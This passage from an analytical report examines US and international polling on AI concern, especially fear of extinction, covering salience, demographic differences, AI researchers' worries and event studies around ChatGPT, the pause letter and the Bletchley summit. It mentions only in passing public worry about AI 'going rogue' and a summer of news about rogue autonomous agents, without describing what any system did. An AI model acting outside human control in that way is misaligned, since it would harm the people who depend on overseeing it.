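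| Sanders and Catalini, October 2026 | Any number of priorities for Congress | About 40%, for new AI laws | Cost of living, about 80% |

The first and third figures for AI are upper limits. AI wasn't among AP-NORC's ten most common answers, and the tenth got 13%. It also wasn't among the answers Pew listed, all of which got at least 4%.

About one in twenty voters or fewer choose AI when they can pick only one or two issues, but more than a third do when the pollster mentions AI and they can pick as many as they like. In October, AI was still well behind health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%), though it did respectably for a subject that hardly anyone brings up unprompted. About as many voters wanted Congress to pass AI laws as wanted it to investigate the Trump administration. We can't tell from these polls whether AI moved up during 2026, because their questions differed.

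On election day, the economy was the most important issue for about 4 in 10 voters and the state of democracy for about 3 in 10, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined. The economy also led Gallup's pre-election poll, along with health care and the Iran war, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026).

In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be. Staff who believe voters have other priorities have less reason to press for AI legislation, even if most voters say they want it.

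### Which AI worries come first

Even people who think about AI mostly worry about something other than extinction. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, commissioned the largest survey on this (Anthropic, 2026). YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents rated how much each of 20 possible harms from AI worried them. The most common worries were job loss (64%), people becoming unable to think for themselves because they depend on AI (56%), and misinformation (52%).

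Anthropic gave no figure for AI "going rogue", but reported that fewer people worried about it than about criminal use, surveillance or terrorism. Only three harms worried a majority, and every harm worried at least a quarter of respondents, so the share for AI going rogue must be between about 25% and 50%. That is a lot of people, but Anthropic counted anyone who chose one of the top four points on a five-point scale as worried, so even "somewhat worried" was enough. An AI company has an interest in how the public sees these risks, although it's hard to see how that interest would have put job loss first. The survey took place before the events of 2026, so the order may have changed since.

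Anthropic described the most common worries as near-term and concrete, and pointed out that they all predate AI. Machines replaced workers long before AI did, and social media spread misinformation. Extinction by AI has no precedent outside fiction. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge risks by how easily examples come to mind. If so, people should worry more about harms they have seen other technologies cause than about extinction.

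People can worry about a harm from AI without having suffered it themselves. Only about a fifth of respondents who worried about dependence on AI would feel significant disruption if it became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. People also worry about jobs mostly on behalf of others. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 62% of Americans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but only 22% of those with a job were very or fairly worried about their own. This may partly explain why even job loss, the most common worry about AI, hasn't made AI a top issue.

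### Why concern does not become a priority

A voter who says AI will probably end humanity might still not rank it as a priority. Other problems may seem more pressing, nothing may seem likely to help, the danger may feel remote, or the voter may never have really believed it. More than one of these explanations may be true, and the polls test some better than others.

The best-supported explanation is that AI competes with other problems. Many people who leave AI out of their top two include it when they can choose freely, as they would if AI mattered to them but less than their bills. Competition can't be the whole explanation, though. In December 2025, 24% of the Observatory's respondents named AI as a likely cause of extinction. That month, AP-NORC let people name up to five problems, and at most 13% mentioned AI. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many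 people who connect AI with extinction don't think of it when asked what the government should do.

People may rank AI low because they feel helpless about it. In AP-NORC's poll, only 11% were very or extremely confident that the federal government would make progress on important problems in 2026, and 66% had little or no confidence. But that question covered problems in general, and 44% still named immigration, so general pessimism can't explain why AI in particular ranks low. People might still feel especially helpless about AI. Only 20% of Anthropic's respondents trusted the federal government to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and only 15% trusted AI companies. Yet 71% wanted the government to be involved, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 8 in 10 adults thought the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control.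 People who had given up would be unlikely to answer that way, though some may want the government to act without expecting it to succeed. Testing this explanation properly would require asking people whether anything can still be done about AI.

The Argument's staff argued that the danger of AI stays theoretical to people until they see AI affect their own lives, and that opinion can move quickly once they do. They compared it to abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, polls showed that overturning it was unpopular but gave little sign of how much it would hurt Republicans. AP-NORC's figures partly support this argument. In 2020, 2% of Americans named abortion or women's rights as a problem for the government to work on, and in December 2024, 16% did. A year later the share had fallen to 4%, although the ruling still stood, so even a danger that has become real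 may not stay a priority for long.

Data centers may be a better comparison, because they are the part of the AI industry that people can see from their homes. In a Gallup poll in October 2026, 30% of registered voters called data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, according to EconoTimes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities of voters opposed having one in their community. These results fit the idea that people give priority to what is close to them. But voters' worry about data centers may really be about electricity bills, which would make it another cost-of-living issue.

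The remaining possibility is that many respondents don't mean what they tell the pollster. Calling extinction "likely" takes no effort, and some people may do so because the question makes it sound reasonable, or because they dislike AI and want to show it. The 27% in The Argument's poll ranked AI about as often as everyone else, as they would if most of them were answering this way. But a sincere belief in a catastrophe fifty years away would produce much the same result. The Observatory's open question can't settle it either, because it asks everyone for three causes, and people who think extinction is almost impossible may still write down AI to fill a line.

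Asking people when they expect a catastrophe from AI would help to show whether they rank AI low because they don't really believe the catastrophe will happen or because they think it is far off. If most people who said they expected extinction within ten years still left AI out of their top five issues, distance in time couldn't explain it. Disbelief would then be the more likely explanation, at least among those who also thought something could be done.

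## Which groups pay attention: age, sex, income, politics, AI use, country and profession

Americans who are wariest of AI in general are not always the most worried about extinction. In 2023 older people were more uneasy than younger people about AI in daily life, but adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and over to be concerned that AI would end the human race. Most polls with results by group cover only AI in general, so they don't show who fears extinction. Nearly all of them also measure concern, not salience.

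### Age

Pew Research Center has asked its question about AI in daily life every year since 2021. These are the percentages of Americans who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |

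The national figure for concern was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, largely because a 13-point rise among adults under 30 offset a 12-point fall among those aged 50 to 64. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. Even if only 400 people in each survey were under 30, the margin of error for the change in that group would be about 7 points, or 9 with a typical allowance for weighting, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

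Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, has similar results. The share of under-30s who believed AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, while the share of all adults hardly changed (from 40% to 39%). In the last year, the share of young adults with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%.

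Young adults seem to worry mostly about immediate harms. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% between 2024 and 2026 in Pew's polls, and from 62% to 75% in a single year in Gallup's. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports, from an October survey of 5,273 adults, that young people were also driving a rise in worry about AI's effects on the environment and education. Expected job losses can't fully explain young adults' concern, because people aged 50 to 64 were just as likely to expect them (72%) but became less concerned about AI overall. Perhaps the prospect is worse for someone starting a career, but neither pollster tested that.

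Young adults are wary of AI despite being familiar with it. In *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. The youngest were also the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative, compared with 35% of the oldest. Part of that gap arises because more of the oldest weren't sure (21%, compared with 8% of the youngest). Excluding people who weren't sure, the figures are 52% and 44%, which narrows the gap from 13 points to 8. Similar shares of every age group (61% to 65%) thought AI was advancing too quickly.

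In YouGov's April 2023 poll, young people were more concerned than older people about AI ending humanity (60% against 30%), but most of that gap probably had little to do with AI. Young people were also more concerned about human extinction from any cause (62% against 29%) and more likely to think that humanity would end within ten years (30% against 13%). The age gap was about as large for asteroids, alien invasions and acts of God as it was for AI. Only nuclear weapons and world war worried old and young alike, and one guess is that the Cold War made those two dangers vivid to older people. Pew and Gallup did not ask about extinction, so we don't know whether young adults' fear of it has grown along with their general wariness of AI.

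### Sex and income

Women are more negative about AI than men in both the United States and Britain. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years. Women were more likely than men to expect a negative effect (33% versus 27%) and less likely to expect a positive one (17% versus 29%).

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,000 people in the United Kingdom, in which 30% of men and 18% of women agreed that AI is positive for humanity. In a separate survey of 1,000 university students, 43% agreed, compared with 24% of the general public. The difference between the sexes was about the same among students, with 52% of men and 39% of women agreeing.

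Men might be more positive about AI because they use it more, but the evidence for this is mixed. Pew Research Center (2026) found that American men were more likely than women to use Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Claude, but 44% of both men and women used ChatGPT, by far the most popular chatbot. None of the surveys here shows why women are more negative.

Neither Pew nor King's College London asked about extinction in these questions. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a closer test, a survey of 403 Americans that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Participants rated their concern about 16 AI issues from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Across all the issues, women averaged about a quarter of a point higher than men with otherwise similar characteristics. The difference was clearest for autonomous weapons and inequality. The study listed no such difference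 for superintelligence, which the survey defined as AI that far surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilization, perhaps harmfully. But it listed only correlations above 0.15, so a smaller difference may exist.

The main evidence on income is a Seismic Foundation survey, which *From Catastrophic to Concrete* uses to argue for messages about everyday harms. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned about AI's negative effects, and men and better-off people were more optimistic.

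*From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that poorer people worry more about AI because they are more likely to feel that the system is failing them, and they distrust AI as part of that system. Wealthier people tend to trust institutions, and AI along with them, because the system works for them. This is plausible, but the evidence about trust comes from a different survey, so it doesn't show that the people who distrust institutions are the same ones who worry about AI. A simpler possibility is that poorer people have less to live on if they lose their jobs, and Seismic did find that worry about jobs was stronger at lower incomes.

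Travis M. found no effect of income or social class on concern in the United States. This is only weak evidence against a small effect, because a survey of 403 people would often miss a correlation weaker than about 0.14.

### Dividing people by attitude instead

Seismic also grouped people by what they think. The hope was to find groups that worry about AI and are willing to do something about it, whatever their age or income. The method had four steps:

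1. Respondents answered 15 questions, each by placing themselves on a scale between two opposite statements.
2. Principal component analysis combined answers that tend to go together into a smaller number of scores. Without this step, a theme with five questions would count five times as much as a theme with one.
3. A Gaussian mixture model then treated the respondents as a blend of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. In symbols, p(x) = Σ πₖ N(x | μₖ, Σₖ), where *x* is a person's set of scores, πₖ is the share of people in cluster *k*, μₖ is the cluster's center and Σₖ describes its spread. Each respondent went into the cluster they most probably belonged to.
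4. To choose the number of clusters, Seismic used the Bayesian Information Criterion, −2 ln L + q ln n, where *L* measures how well the model fits, *q* is the number of quantities it has to estimate and *n* is the number of people. Lower is better. With about 10,000 people, each extra quantity adds 9.2, so a more complicated model has to fit considerably better to win.

Seismic picked out five of the resulting 20 segments, whose members tended toward civic action and either worried about AI or had jobs exposed to it. One, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", represents an estimated 20.2 million people in the five countries. They tend to be highly educated, follow the news, and join protests much more often than average. They are avid users of AI and would be more willing than most to let it manage their money or mentor their children, but they are also very worried about its risks.

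The twenty clusters may not represent twenty kinds of people. The criterion selects the number of bell curves that best describes the data, and describing a single group with a skewed distribution can require several curves. The clusters are also small, averaging about 500 people, or 100 per country. Seismic chose the segments because they were both worried and active, so those traits are not a finding. The more interesting result is that a group of enthusiastic users can be acutely worried, which suggests that liking AI does not rule out fearing it.

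### AI use

YouGov's April 2023 poll also found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so frequent users weren't more anxious about everything, although they were also more concerned about some of the other threats.

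Using AI might make people worry, if seeing what the tools can do makes a more powerful version easier to imagine. Use and worry could also occur together without either causing the other, because people who follow AI news might both try the tools and hear the warnings. Or worried people might use AI to keep up with it.

Age is another possible cause, since young people use AI more and were more concerned about extinction, but it can't easily explain the whole gap. If only age mattered, frequent users could be no more concerned than the most concerned age group, apparently the under-30s at 60%. Even to get close to the 63% observed among frequent users, almost all of them would have to be under 30.

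If use made people worry about AI in general, concern should have risen most in the age groups where use grew most. Combining the figures from Gottfried and colleagues with Pew's yearly question gives these changes between 2024 and 2026, in percentage points:

| Age | Use chatbots | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +11 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +20 | +4 |
| 50–64 | +17 | −9 |
| 65 and over | +11 | 0 |

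There is no such pattern. Concern even fell among people aged 50 to 64, whose use rose by 17 points. This evidence is weak because it covers only four groups and Pew slightly changed how it asked about chatbots. It also does not cover concern about extinction. Still, it makes it less plausible that use generally has a strong effect on worry.

Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to matter much either. In Clearer Thinking's survey, the correlation between how much people said they knew about AI and how concerned they were was −0.06, which could easily be chance. People may misjudge their own knowledge, but the survey also included an experiment that avoids this problem. About half the participants, chosen at random, read only a one-sentence definition of each issue, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer version raised average concern by 0.14 points on the 0–4 scale,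 too little to distinguish from chance with about 200 people in each group. Travis M. suggested that people might already have had settled views, or been too concerned already for a description to add much.

In YouGov's poll, frequent AI users were at least as likely as Americans overall to support a pause in AI development, but they were also more likely to oppose one and far less likely to be unsure. Using AI may do more to give people an opinion than to push them toward a particular one. To test this, researchers would have to follow people from before they start using AI, or give some of them access at random.

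### Politics

In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Concern about extinction differed widely by ideology by September 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned that AI could end humanity, but only 44% of conservatives.

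These results look contradictory, but they are compatible. They come from different questions and different dates, and ideology isn't the same as party. The direction of change is also the same in both:

| Poll | Republicans or conservatives | Democrats or liberals | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2023 (AI in daily life) | 59% | 46% | +13 |
| Pew, 2025 | 50% | 51% | −1 |
| YouGov, 2023 (extinction) | 45% | 42% | +3 |
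| YouGov, September 2026 | 44% | 61% | −17 |

Republicans and Democrats became equally concerned on Pew's question because Republicans grew less concerned and Democrats grew more concerned. On YouGov's question, liberals' answers shifted by 19 points while conservatives' didn't change. Even if each YouGov poll included only 300 liberals, the margin of error for that shift would be about 8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

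The partisan gap is even larger when people are asked how serious AI's risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered them very serious.

Zaller's model would attribute the gap to what liberals and conservatives were hearing from their leaders. These figures can't test that, because they don't separate people who follow politics closely from those who don't. If inattentive liberals shifted as much as attentive ones, something other than leaders' messages must have caused the shift.

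Another explanation is that people worry more about a dangerous technology when they distrust the government in charge of it. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats (54%) trusted the European Union to do so. This would explain why Republicans were the more concerned party under President Biden. But it also implies that conservatives' concern about extinction should have dropped substantially after Trump took office, and it fell by only one point. Both explanations could be partly true, and neither has strong evidence. YouGov's two dates also don't show when liberals' views changed, or whether they changed gradually or suddenly.

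Clearer Thinking's survey, which came between Pew's 2025 poll and YouGov's September 2026 poll, found almost no political divide. More conservative participants were somewhat less concerned about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and bias (−0.16), but the survey found no clear relationship between politics and concern about the other 14 issues, including superintelligence. Travis M. concluded that concern about AI had not yet become politicized.

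### How little a person's group predicts

Travis M. also tested how well 12 personal characteristics together predict concern, measured as each participant's average rating across the 16 issues. The characteristics were age, sex, education, knowledge of AI, three measures of political outlook, social class, income, how urban or rural their area was, religiosity and spirituality. Only being a woman and being spiritual had effects that were both statistically significant and more than negligible. All 12 characteristics together explained 8% of the variance.

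Variance measures how widely people's scores differ. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and the share a model explains is

R² = 1 − (variance of the model's errors) / (variance of the scores).

Here R² was 0.08, so the 12 characteristics left 92% of the variation unexplained. Because variance uses squared distances, the typical error was still √0.92, or 96%, of what it would be if one guessed the average for everyone. Even the 8% may be too high, because a model with 12 characteristics and about 400 people would explain about 3% by chance if none of the characteristics had any effect.

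It may seem odd that groups can differ by 17 or 30 points and predict so little. The reason is that people within each group differ from one another far more than the groups do. For two groups of equal size, in which shares p₁ and p₂ are concerned and the overall share is p, the fraction of the variance explained is

((p₁ − p₂) / 2)² / (p(1 − p)).

Applied to YouGov's figures for extinction, the formula gives:

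| Groups | Concerned | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 and 65 or over, 2023 | 60% and 30% | 9% |
| Frequent users and non-users, 2023 | 63% and 37% | 7% |
| Liberals and conservatives, 2026 | 61% and 44% | 3% |

Knowing whether a person is liberal or conservative barely helps in guessing whether they are concerned about extinction by AI. In a group split equally between liberals and conservatives, guessing that everyone is concerned would be right 52.5% of the time. Guessing that the liberals are concerned and the conservatives are not would be right 58.5% of the time. A campaign that has to persuade millions of people might still find that six-point difference valuable.

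The 8% figure may not hold for AI opinion in general. The model left out how often people use AI, and the survey took place before the political gap of September 2026. Most of the 16 issues were immediate harms and only one was superintelligence, so the average mainly measures general unease. People who worried about one issue tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. Some of that correlation may come from people who gave high ratings to everything, since all 16 questions used the same scale in the same direction.

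Clearer Thinking asked each participant how concerned they were about AI's effects on society and on their own life. Some 43% were more concerned about society, 2.4% were more concerned about their own life, and 54% were equally concerned about both. High concern about society was expressed by 55% of participants, and 35% expressed high concern about their own life.

Travis M. did not test why. People may learn about society from alarming news and about their own lives from experience, which has mostly been uneventful so far. The result suggests that few of these people had extinction in mind, since it would kill them along with everyone else. But someone who expected extinction only after their own death could still worry more for society.

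### Countries

Americans are more concerned about AI in daily life than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked about it, according to Faverio and Kikuchi's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (2026). Awareness also varies. In the median country, 34% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% had heard a little and 14% had heard nothing at all, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025).

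The most optimistic countries are largely in Southeast Asia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses surveys by the polling company Ipsos in 30 countries. Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore have consistently ranked near the top for optimism, and over 80% of respondents there expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. People who fear a catastrophe would also expect profound change, so the 80% figure isn't evidence of optimism by itself.

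In Ipsos surveys, the share of people who agreed that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Great Britain. Europeans were still less positive than people in parts of Asia and Latin America. The growing pessimism of young Americans is therefore not part of a uniform worldwide trend, although the Ipsos figures don't cover 2026.

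Experience with AI may partly explain the differences. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). According to Melbourne Business School's summary, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, people in emerging economies were more likely than those in advanced economies to say they had training in AI and understood it. But online surveys in poorer countries tend to miss people without good internet access, who probably know less about AI. People in fast-growing economies may also associate new technology with rising incomes. None of these surveys separates these explanations.

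In the United States, frequent AI users were more concerned about extinction than non-users, so a pattern across countries isn't enough to show that using AI makes people less afraid of it. People can also be optimistic about AI's benefits and still fear a catastrophe. British university students were much more positive about AI than the general public, but 34% of them thought it would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, compared with 22% of the public. About half of that difference disappears if people who said they didn't know are left out.

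There is very little data for comparing countries' views on extinction beyond the British and American answers to the open question about its likely causes. The surveys that include Asia and Latin America cover excitement, benefits and daily life, so they can't show whether people in Indonesia or Brazil are less afraid of extinction than Americans or have just heard less about it.

### Employers and AI researchers

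King's College London surveyed 506 senior decision-makers at British businesses with more than ten employees. They were almost as worried as workers about the economic effects of AI job losses (63% against 69%), but much less likely to expect AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates (37% against 54%). Employers may know more about their own plans, and only 15% said AI was mainly replacing workers in their organization at the time. They also have more to gain from cheaper labor, which may make the prospect look better to them than to their staff.

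Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. Respondents answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?", and Karanam, with some help from colleagues, read and sorted 3,718 answers by hand.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
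| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk ranked sixteenth on the full list, and its share was about the same among university and industry researchers. The sampling error is about 0.6 points either way, but researchers who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't.

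The 3.4% understates how many researchers worry about losing control of AI. "Alignment and control" means keeping AI in line with human values and under human direction, and warnings about advanced AI usually describe extinction as the result of a failure to do so. The shares for all the categories on the full list add up to about 137%, so some answers were counted in more than one category, and the share that mentioned at least one of the last four worries in the table is somewhere between 4% and 10%. Some answers about malicious use could also refer to catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, because few respondents specified what kind of misuse they meant. Karanam acknowledged that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

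Karanam concluded that researchers mostly weren't preoccupied with extinction, and the answers support this. The title goes further and suggests that they aren't concerned about it, but the survey measured salience rather than concern. A researcher who gave extinction a 10% chance could still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening.

Researchers and the public seem to agree that people using AI to do harm are a more pressing danger than AI acting on its own. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The 33% is much higher than any comparable figure for researchers, but Quinnipiac offered only two main answers and asked after a summer of news about rogue agents. Karanam's respondents had answered by 2025 and could give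 any answer.

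## Polls and searches before and after events, 2022 to 2025

The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. National polls did not shift as much after the Bletchley summit of November 2023 or the reports of teenage suicides in August 2025. Concern about extinction fell after the warnings of spring 2023 and returned to its earlier level only in 2026.

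### How to estimate an event's effect

An event study compares polls from before and after an event and subtracts the change that would have happened anyway. In its simplest form,

effect = (y₂ − y₁) − b·m

where *y₁* and *y₂* are the shares of people concerned before and after, *m* is the number of months between the two polls, and *b* is the monthly drift, which has to come from other polls. Nobody can observe what opinion would have done without the event, so the method assumes that the drift would have continued.

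An effect can appear and fade between polls that are far apart. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) describes long-run, comparable data on AI opinion as rare, and the YouGov surveys it relies on appear only twice a year. On average, an event therefore happens three months before the next poll. By then, the 10-point spike described earlier, which halves every two months, has shrunk to 3.5 points. In polls of about 1,100 people, a change has to exceed 5 or 6 points to stand out from chance, so two similar readings can rule out a large lasting change but not a temporary spike.

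Even daily polling doesn't fully solve this. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) tracked opinion every day from April to late August 2025 through interviews with more than 10,000 Americans, or roughly 70 a day. With so few interviews, opinion would have to move by about 6 points from one week to the next before anyone could be confident that it had moved.

A change in a poll's wording can also look like a change in opinion, as the Monmouth and Rethink Priorities polls of early 2023 showed. And when several events fall between two polls, the formula gives only their combined effect. Some researchers start from the data and look for the event afterward. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) identified months in which news articles or Google searches on nine topics were well above trend, and found 48 peaks in news and 40 in searches. Two AI models were then asked to name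 a prominent event for each peak. But almost every month contains some prominent event, so this method will usually find a plausible cause even for a peak that had a different one.

### The two American series

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports the results of its question about daily life for six years in a row.

| Pew interview dates | People surveyed | More concerned than excited |
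|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 10,260 | 37% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 11,004 | 38% |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 11,201 | 52% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 5,410 | 51% |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 5,023 | 50% |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 | 52% |

The last four figures differ by no more than chance would explain. YouGov's question about the end of the human race has varied more.

| YouGov interview dates | People surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
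|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| March 14–18, 2024 | 1,073 | 39% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The fall from 46% to 36% is far too large to be sampling error, and YouGov pointed it out at the time. The rise from 37% to 43% in the spring of 2025 is only just outside the margin of error. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), 18% of people were unsure, up from 13% in April 2023. Among those who gave an opinion, 54% were concerned, compared with 53% in 2023, so concern had fully recovered.

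The YouGov polls aren't perfectly comparable, but their differences probably don't explain the dip. The 2023 polls covered all adults, while the later ones covered only citizens. The surrounding questions also changed. In March 2025, YouGov asked about extinction soon after listing 15 other harms that AI might cause, whereas the questions it published from its March 2024 poll include no such list. A list of harms would probably make people more worried, yet the March 2025 figure is one of the lowest. When YouGov changed the question order in April 2023, the result stayed at 46%.

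Another possible explanation is that people calmed down as they got used to AI. The share who never used AI tools fell from 37% in March 2024 to 31% in March 2025 and 26% in the spring of 2026. But concern fell slightly over the first year and rose by 8 points over the second, so growing familiarity can't account for both changes.

### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Pew began interviewing less than two weeks later and found almost the same level of concern as the year before, so the release had no visible immediate effect. Eight months later, concern was 14 points higher. Alec Tyson, an associate director of research at Pew, told TechNewsWorld that this was "a notable shift in public opinion".

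Before that, concern had risen by less than 0.1 points a month, which would have added about half a point by August 2023. The formula therefore gives an effect of about 13 points, with a margin of roughly 2 points.

That is the combined effect of everything that happened between the two polls. Millions of people tried ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, on March 14, and the pause letter followed on March 22. In early May, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Pew's two polls can't show how much each event contributed.

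Growing awareness of AI wasn't enough to produce this rise in concern. The same survey, Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), found that the share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose by 7 points, to 33%. In December 2022, that group had been less concerned than people who had heard a little (31% against 39%). If 7% of the population had moved from the second group to the first and adopted its views, total concern would have fallen by about half a point. Instead, concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and 19 among those who had heard a little, so people didn't need to follow AI closely to become more concerned.

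*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) counted articles about AI on a set of news sites in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842, and Google searches followed the same pattern. Some outlets had hardly covered AI before the release. For example, only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months. BuzzFeed had already covered AI regularly, and its number of articles on the subject only tripled.

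Pew's December poll found no change in concern, although coverage had been rising since around the end of November. People may need months of news before their views change, or the following spring's news may have been more alarming.

Perhaps little of the new coverage was about catastrophe, at least in Sweden. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted Swedish press articles by the kind of risk they discussed. After ChatGPT's release, articles about short-term risks increased the most, while articles about long-term risks increased only modestly. Most articles made no central argument about risk. If American coverage was similar, warnings of extinction probably don't explain most of the rise in the Pew series, especially since Pew asked about daily life.

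The Pew series clearly fits the lasting step among the four patterns, because concern jumped once and then stayed at the new level for three years. But the jump came during the first seven months of 2023, not right after ChatGPT's release, and ChatGPT's growing popularity is only one possible cause.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

There is no proper baseline for measuring the pause letter's effect. YouGov first asked its extinction question twelve days after the letter appeared, so the 46% could be the normal level of concern, a temporary peak or a new lasting level. The Existential Risk Observatory asked its open question both before and after the letter, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also in the news between the two surveys, so the 5-point rise can't be attributed to the letter.

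There is some evidence that support for the letter's proposal fell quickly. On April 3, 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause. Between April 7 and 11, YouGov asked about 330 people the same question, in the same words, and 61% supported it. That drop is slightly more than chance would explain. YouGov asked the question this time after a series of questions about human extinction, which should have raised support if it had any effect. In both polls, 46% were concerned about extinction, so support for a pause may have fallen while concern stayed the same.

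Over the following 20 months, concern about extinction fell too. At least two of the patterns fit the decline:

| Poll | Observed | Steady drift of −0.5 points a month | Spike of 11 points above 35%, halving every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% | 42% | 41% |
| March 2024 | 39% | 40% | 39% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 36% | 37% |

The spike and drift models both match every poll to within its sampling error. A poll from early 2023 could have distinguished them, because concern before the letter would have been about 35% under the spike model and at least 46% under the drift model. A lasting step is the least likely pattern. Concern did not stay at its April 2023 level, so something else would have had to push it down over the same months.

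YouGov measured concern before and after the extinction statement, finding 46% in April and 43% in November. If concern was already falling by half a point a month, it would have been about 42% in November without the statement, so the estimated effect is 1 point, plus or minus about 3. The statement therefore had little or no lasting effect on the national figure, though it could have caused a spike in June that was over by November.

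### The Bletchley summit

On November 1 and 2, 2023, the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and AI companies discussed the dangers of the most advanced systems. That week, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that when AI comes up, 18% of Britons think first of the risks to humanity's survival and 50% think first of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs. These figures and the answers to the survey's other questions were essentially the same as in May.

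This question comes closer to measuring salience than YouGov's American one, because it is about what people think of first rather than how worried they are. The result suggests that neither the extinction statement nor the months of coverage before the summit changed what AI brings to mind. It can't show the effect of the summit itself, because YouGov published the results during the summit or just before it. May isn't a clean baseline either, because the pause letter had been in the news that spring.

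The American poll of November 20 is a better test of the summit's effect. YouGov (2023) ran it less than three weeks after the summit, when a spike that halves every two months would still have been about four-fifths of its original size. Concern was 3 points lower than in April. The summit could have raised concern only if concern had fallen well below 43% by October, and there is no poll from that month.

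The summit fits none of the four patterns, except as one point in a downward drift that may have already begun. Birkland's theory of focusing events would predict this, since a planned meeting of officials isn't sudden and harms nobody. The summit also took place in Britain, and many Americans may not have heard of it.

### The reports of teenage suicides

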